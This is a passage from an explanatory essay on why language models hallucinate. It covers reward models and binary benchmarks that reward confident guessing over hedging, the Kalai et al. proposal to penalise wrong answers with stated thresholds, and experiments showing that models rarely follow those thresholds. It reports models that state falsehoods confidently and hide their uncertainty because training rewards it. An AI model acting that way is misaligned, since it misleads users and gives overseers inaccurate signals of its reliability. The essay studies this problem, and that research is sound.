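A rival explanation involves human preferences rather than benchmarks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually relies on a reward model, which predicts the responses people will prefer. If people dislike hedging, the chatbot will learn to avoid it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) lists this alongside binary grading as a cause of hallucination, and there is direct evidence for it.

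*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for statements with added expressions of certainty and −1.86 for those with added expressions of doubt. Human raters also marked down doubt, and they chose plain statements slightly more often than ones with added certainty. Models trained on human feedback used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, whereas base models did the opposite.

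Later work also found that reward models favor confident answers. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that when identical responses were given different confidence scores, reward models consistently preferred the one with the higher score, whether the response was good or bad. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that the reward models it tested favored wrong answers stated directly over hedged ones. Their accuracy at recognizing correct answers also fell by 22.6% on average when those answers expressed uncertainty.

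Since SimpleQA's grades ignore hedging, grading on accuracy gives a model a reason to answer but no reason to sound sure. The confident tone would make sense if raters dislike hedging and reward models score hedged answers lower.

It is less clear that raters cause the guessing itself. Most of these studies concern hedged answers, not abstentions. The TruthRL experiments based rewards on correctness rather than on which answers people liked, and abstention still vanished under the binary version. Wei, Yang and colleagues also report results for versions trained with human-feedback methods. These still abstained on about 16% of questions (Qwen) and 21% (Llama), which was no lower than before or only marginally lower. One small comparison can't settle how commercial reward models behave, but the preprint also notes that human feedback has reduced some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories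 and common misconceptions.

The two pressures can easily operate together, with binary rewards training a model to answer and human preferences training it to leave out the doubt. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, also treat the effects of scoring and human feedback as complementary. If that is right, new scoring rules on benchmarks would leave part of the problem in place while reward models still penalize an honest "I'm not sure".

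## The proposal to penalize confident errors, its trial and its reception

Kalai and colleagues want tests to deduct points for wrong answers and to tell the model the size of the penalty in advance. Developers could then raise a model's scores by training it to abstain when it is unsure.

### The penalty and the threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p − L(1 − p) points on average. This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). So if a test's designers want answering to pay only above some confidence threshold t, they should set the error penalty at

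L = t/(1 − t).

The expected score of an answer is then (p − t)/(1 − t), which is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below t. The last column of this table gives the expected score for a model that is 60% sure of its answer.

| Threshold t | Penalty L | Expected score at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

The first row is ordinary binary grading. In the OpenAI preprint, Kalai and colleagues suggest the other three thresholds as natural choices, but they misprint the penalty for 0.75 as 2. That penalty corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds, so a model that was 70% sure would gain by answering against the instructions.

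The *Nature* experiments use different wording for an equivalent scoring rule. According to Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), the prompt tells the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below t, and states that an abstention counts as a fraction t of a correct answer. A wrong answer earns nothing. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer, as in the original rule.

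### An old rule with two additions

This arithmetic is not new, and Kalai and colleagues do not claim it is. In 1970 C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that recognize printed characters, showed that a classifier allowed to decline to answer does best by declining whenever its confidence falls below a threshold set by the penalties for errors and refusals. Examiners have used the same idea for decades. Kalai and colleagues list India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the American Mathematics Competitions and older versions of the SAT and GRE, all of which at some time deducted points for wrong answers or gave partial credit for blanks. They also acknowledge that hallucination researchers have studied such penalties thoroughly, and the SimpleQA team had proposed one in 2024.

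Kalai and colleagues claim two changes to how penalties for confident errors are used. The first is to state the penalty in the question (an open rubric). If a test hides its penalty (a closed rubric), developers have to guess how cautious their models should be, and the ranking depends on a number they did not know. A model that often abstains will win if the penalty is high but may lose if it is low. With an open rubric, the same model can in principle do best at every penalty by adjusting its caution to the one stated in the prompt. The exact penalty then matters less, and they think it could even be random. Ideally, they would match it to the real-world harm of an error, but that harm varies too much between uses and users.

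The OpenAI paper cites a predecessor here too. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) had put explicit rewards and penalties into its prompts six months before OpenAI's preprint.

The other change is to put these instructions into the tests that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, instead of building more hallucination tests. One new test would have little effect while nearly all the others still reward guessing. This half of the proposal is more original, but it is also harder to carry out because the people who run popular benchmarks have to agree to it.

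Kalai and colleagues hope models will show "behavioral calibration", which means answering whenever their chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold and otherwise abstaining. The preprint's definition has the inequality backwards. A model need not report its confidence as a percentage, and an auditor can check its behavioral calibration by varying the threshold and seeing how accuracy and error rates change.

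### The trial on four models

For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested open rubrics on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. According to *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide that accompanies their code, they used all of SimpleQA, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. Each model received the questions both alone and with stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. Because the questions alone stated no penalty, the researchers collected those answers once and rescored them at each penalty.

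They then applied a simple method for reducing hallucinations, asking the model each question twice and replacing the answer with "I don't know" if the two responses disagreed. To see why this might help, suppose a model gets a question right half the time and its wrong answers vary. Two attempts will both be right only a quarter of the time, so its accuracy falls from 50% to 25%. But its wrong answers will rarely match, so its error rate falls from 50% to almost nothing. With a penalty of 1, its expected score rises from 0 to about 0.25. The method can't catch a falsehood that the model repeats consistently.

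The results followed this pattern. On the plain questions, the method lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, a loss of about one in seven correct answers. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised the model's score from 0.18 to 0.30. It also raised the other models' open-rubric scores at every penalty. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject a method that improves open-rubric scores.

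Abstaining cannot raise a score when errors carry no penalty (L = 0), so for that setting the researchers used a different method, which picks the better of the two answers. The improvement there is evidence that a second attempt can help, not that abstaining does.

Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. The models did abstain more as the threshold rose, as Moon notes, but still far too rarely.

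The experiment shows that the choice of scoring rule can reverse a decision about a real mitigation. It doesn't test whether open rubrics would change how developers train their models.

### Do models obey a stated penalty?

An open rubric can rank models whether or not they follow it. But for one model to be best at every threshold, as hoped, it would have to change its behavior when the threshold changes. Several groups have tested whether models do this.

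Wu and colleagues gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google multiple-choice questions and told them the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. In one setting, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. Yet on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the models refused only 6–42% of the time in that setting. In another setting, wrong answers lost no points, but the models still refused some questions.

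The models could do the arithmetic, since their refusals in the first setting rose to 93–99% when Wu and colleagues replaced the science questions with a plain gamble on four options. The difficulty came from having to answer a question, judge the answer and weigh the possible gains and losses all at once. Splitting these steps into three separate prompts helped a great deal when the penalty for errors was high. With a penalty of 8, the average GPQA score rose from −3.47 to −1.31, and GPT-4o's rose from −3.21 to −0.05. But both improved scores were still worse than refusing every question would have earned, and when the penalty was low, the split prompts slightly reduced scores.

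Those were models from 2024. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten mostly newer ones, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with penalties of up to 100 for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models still answered almost every question, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where they were usually wrong. Telling them to use their stated confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

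This is surprising, because GPT-5-mini abstained on most SimpleQA questions in the *Nature* rerun even when no penalty was mentioned. Perhaps it has learned to decline certain kinds of question, such as requests for obscure names and dates, rather than to weigh the penalty for an error.

Wang and colleagues also calculated how each model would have scored if a simple program had applied the threshold to its stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average score (adjusted for the size of the penalty) would have risen from −0.54 to −0.09. So its stated confidence contained useful information that the model hadn't used when deciding whether to answer. The score would still have been negative because the model overstated its confidence.

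The most favorable evidence comes from Google DeepMind. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice ones and told GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence fell below a stated threshold. Abstention rose with the threshold, and the model's confidence, measured beforehand, helped predict which questions it would decline. In a separate experiment, the researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, to raise or lower its confidence. The model abstained 66.5% of the time at the lowest confidence setting and 7.0% at the highest, which is strong evidence that confidence drives abstention, at least in that model.

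GPT-4o nevertheless applied the wrong threshold. When it was 80% confident, it abstained about half the time even when the instructions required only 46% confidence. Moon reports from the same study that the model abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%, although a random guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right. A model like this would be more cautious when users asked it to be, but its level of caution would not match the one they requested.

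Moon's own study, from November 2026, gives a reason to doubt that abstention rates show how well models follow a stated threshold. It tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the wording from *Nature*. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, it lowered abstention by 5.5 points. The models were responding to the option to abstain, not to the threshold. Eight other open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, also hardly responded to the threshold when given that line.

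In *I-CALM* (2026), Zong, Li and colleagues got better results by telling the model the scoring rule, asking for its confidence and giving it a short list of principles about honesty. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4, so answering was the better choice only if the model was more than 70% likely to be right. On PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered fell from 97% to 56%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%. Its average score under this rule rose from about −0.05 to about 0.34 points per question.

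Declining every question, however, would have earned 0.40. Asking the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain would have earned about 0.45, but with that prompt the model withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right, compared with about a fifth with the combined prompt. Zong and colleagues found that rewarding abstention had the largest effect of the factors they varied, which fits Moon's finding that the offer matters more than its exact terms.

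Training might succeed where prompts fail, but the first attempts are fragile. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, to follow thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. Afterwards it answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds did answer less as the threshold rose. But both versions almost stopped abstaining when the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words. At a threshold of 0.75, the share of questions they answered rose from a few percent at most to about 93%. The test covers only one small model and one training recipe, but neither version learned to follow thresholds reliably, as the proposal intends.

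Applying the threshold outside the model avoids this problem but requires a reliable estimate of confidence. When Moon calibrated the small models' confidence on one set of trivia questions and applied that calibration to PopQA, the results at a threshold of 0.75 were worse than abstaining on every question.

### Would users put up with it?

Soon after the preprint appeared, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected in *The Conversation* that people want confident answers and would abandon a chatbot that often admitted ignorance. He also argued that estimating uncertainty requires extra computation, which would be expensive for a company that handles millions of queries a day.

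To illustrate the first point, Xing imagined ChatGPT saying "I don't know" to 30% of queries, and presented this as a conservative estimate based on the paper. The paper contains no such estimate. Its closest figure is a hypothetical 20% singleton rate for birthdays, which concerns one kind of fact and a model without post-training. The high abstention rates on SimpleQA don't support the 30% figure either, because that test is deliberately hard for models. How often a chatbot would abstain in ordinary use depends on what people ask and on the confidence threshold, which a developer could set low.

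However, the objection doesn't depend on the number. Studies of reward models found that human raters mark down expressions of doubt, and a company that fears losing customers has a reason to have its chatbot answer even when it is unsure, whatever the benchmarks reward.

The *Nature* experiment cost $2,778.56, including $158.01 for grading. Since each model answered every question twice at each penalty, an answer cost less than two cents on average. The two-answer method at least doubles the cost of a reply, which is negligible for a lawyer checking a deadline but significant for a company with a free chatbot. Xing accepts that the trade-off is different where errors have serious consequences, as in medicine or finance. A model trained to abstain could also reply more cheaply, since it needs only one attempt.

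More knowledge would reduce abstentions but not eliminate them. OpenAI points out in its post that accuracy can never reach 100%, because some questions cannot be answered.

Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold. Someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday does not add that a wrong answer loses three points. Even a model that obeyed every stated threshold would need a default for ordinary conversation, which the open rubric does not supply. A developer would have to choose one under the commercial pressures Xing describes.

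### Uptake in 2026

Some developers and testers now subtract wrong answers from correct ones when they score models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gives a "net score" on factual questions, the share answered correctly minus the share answered wrongly. This is the proposed rule with L = 1. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge across many subjects that uses the same penalty.

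AA-Omniscience also has a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did *not* answer correctly. It measures how often a model that lacks the answer guesses anyway. Live in the Future, a technology site, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 achieved a record accuracy of 57% on the test in April 2026, with a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten. It therefore gave wrong answers to nearly nine-tenths of the remaining 43% of questions, or about 38% of all the questions, and abstained on about 5%. Its score would be about 19 out of 100 with a penalty of 1 and about −57 with a penalty of 3.

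On these figures, OpenAI's flagship model still guessed at nearly everything it didn't know, seven months after the company's researchers had called for tests that discourage guessing. OpenAI evidently hasn't acted on their findings in every product, though GPT-5-mini's high abstention rate on SimpleQA suggests that the company knows how to train a more cautious model.

Both of these scoring schemes apply to tests of factual knowledge, whereas Kalai and colleagues most want to change the general tests of coding, mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI's new instruction for SimpleQA Verified states the scoring rule openly, as the paper proposes, but contrary to the proposal it sets no penalty for wrong answers.
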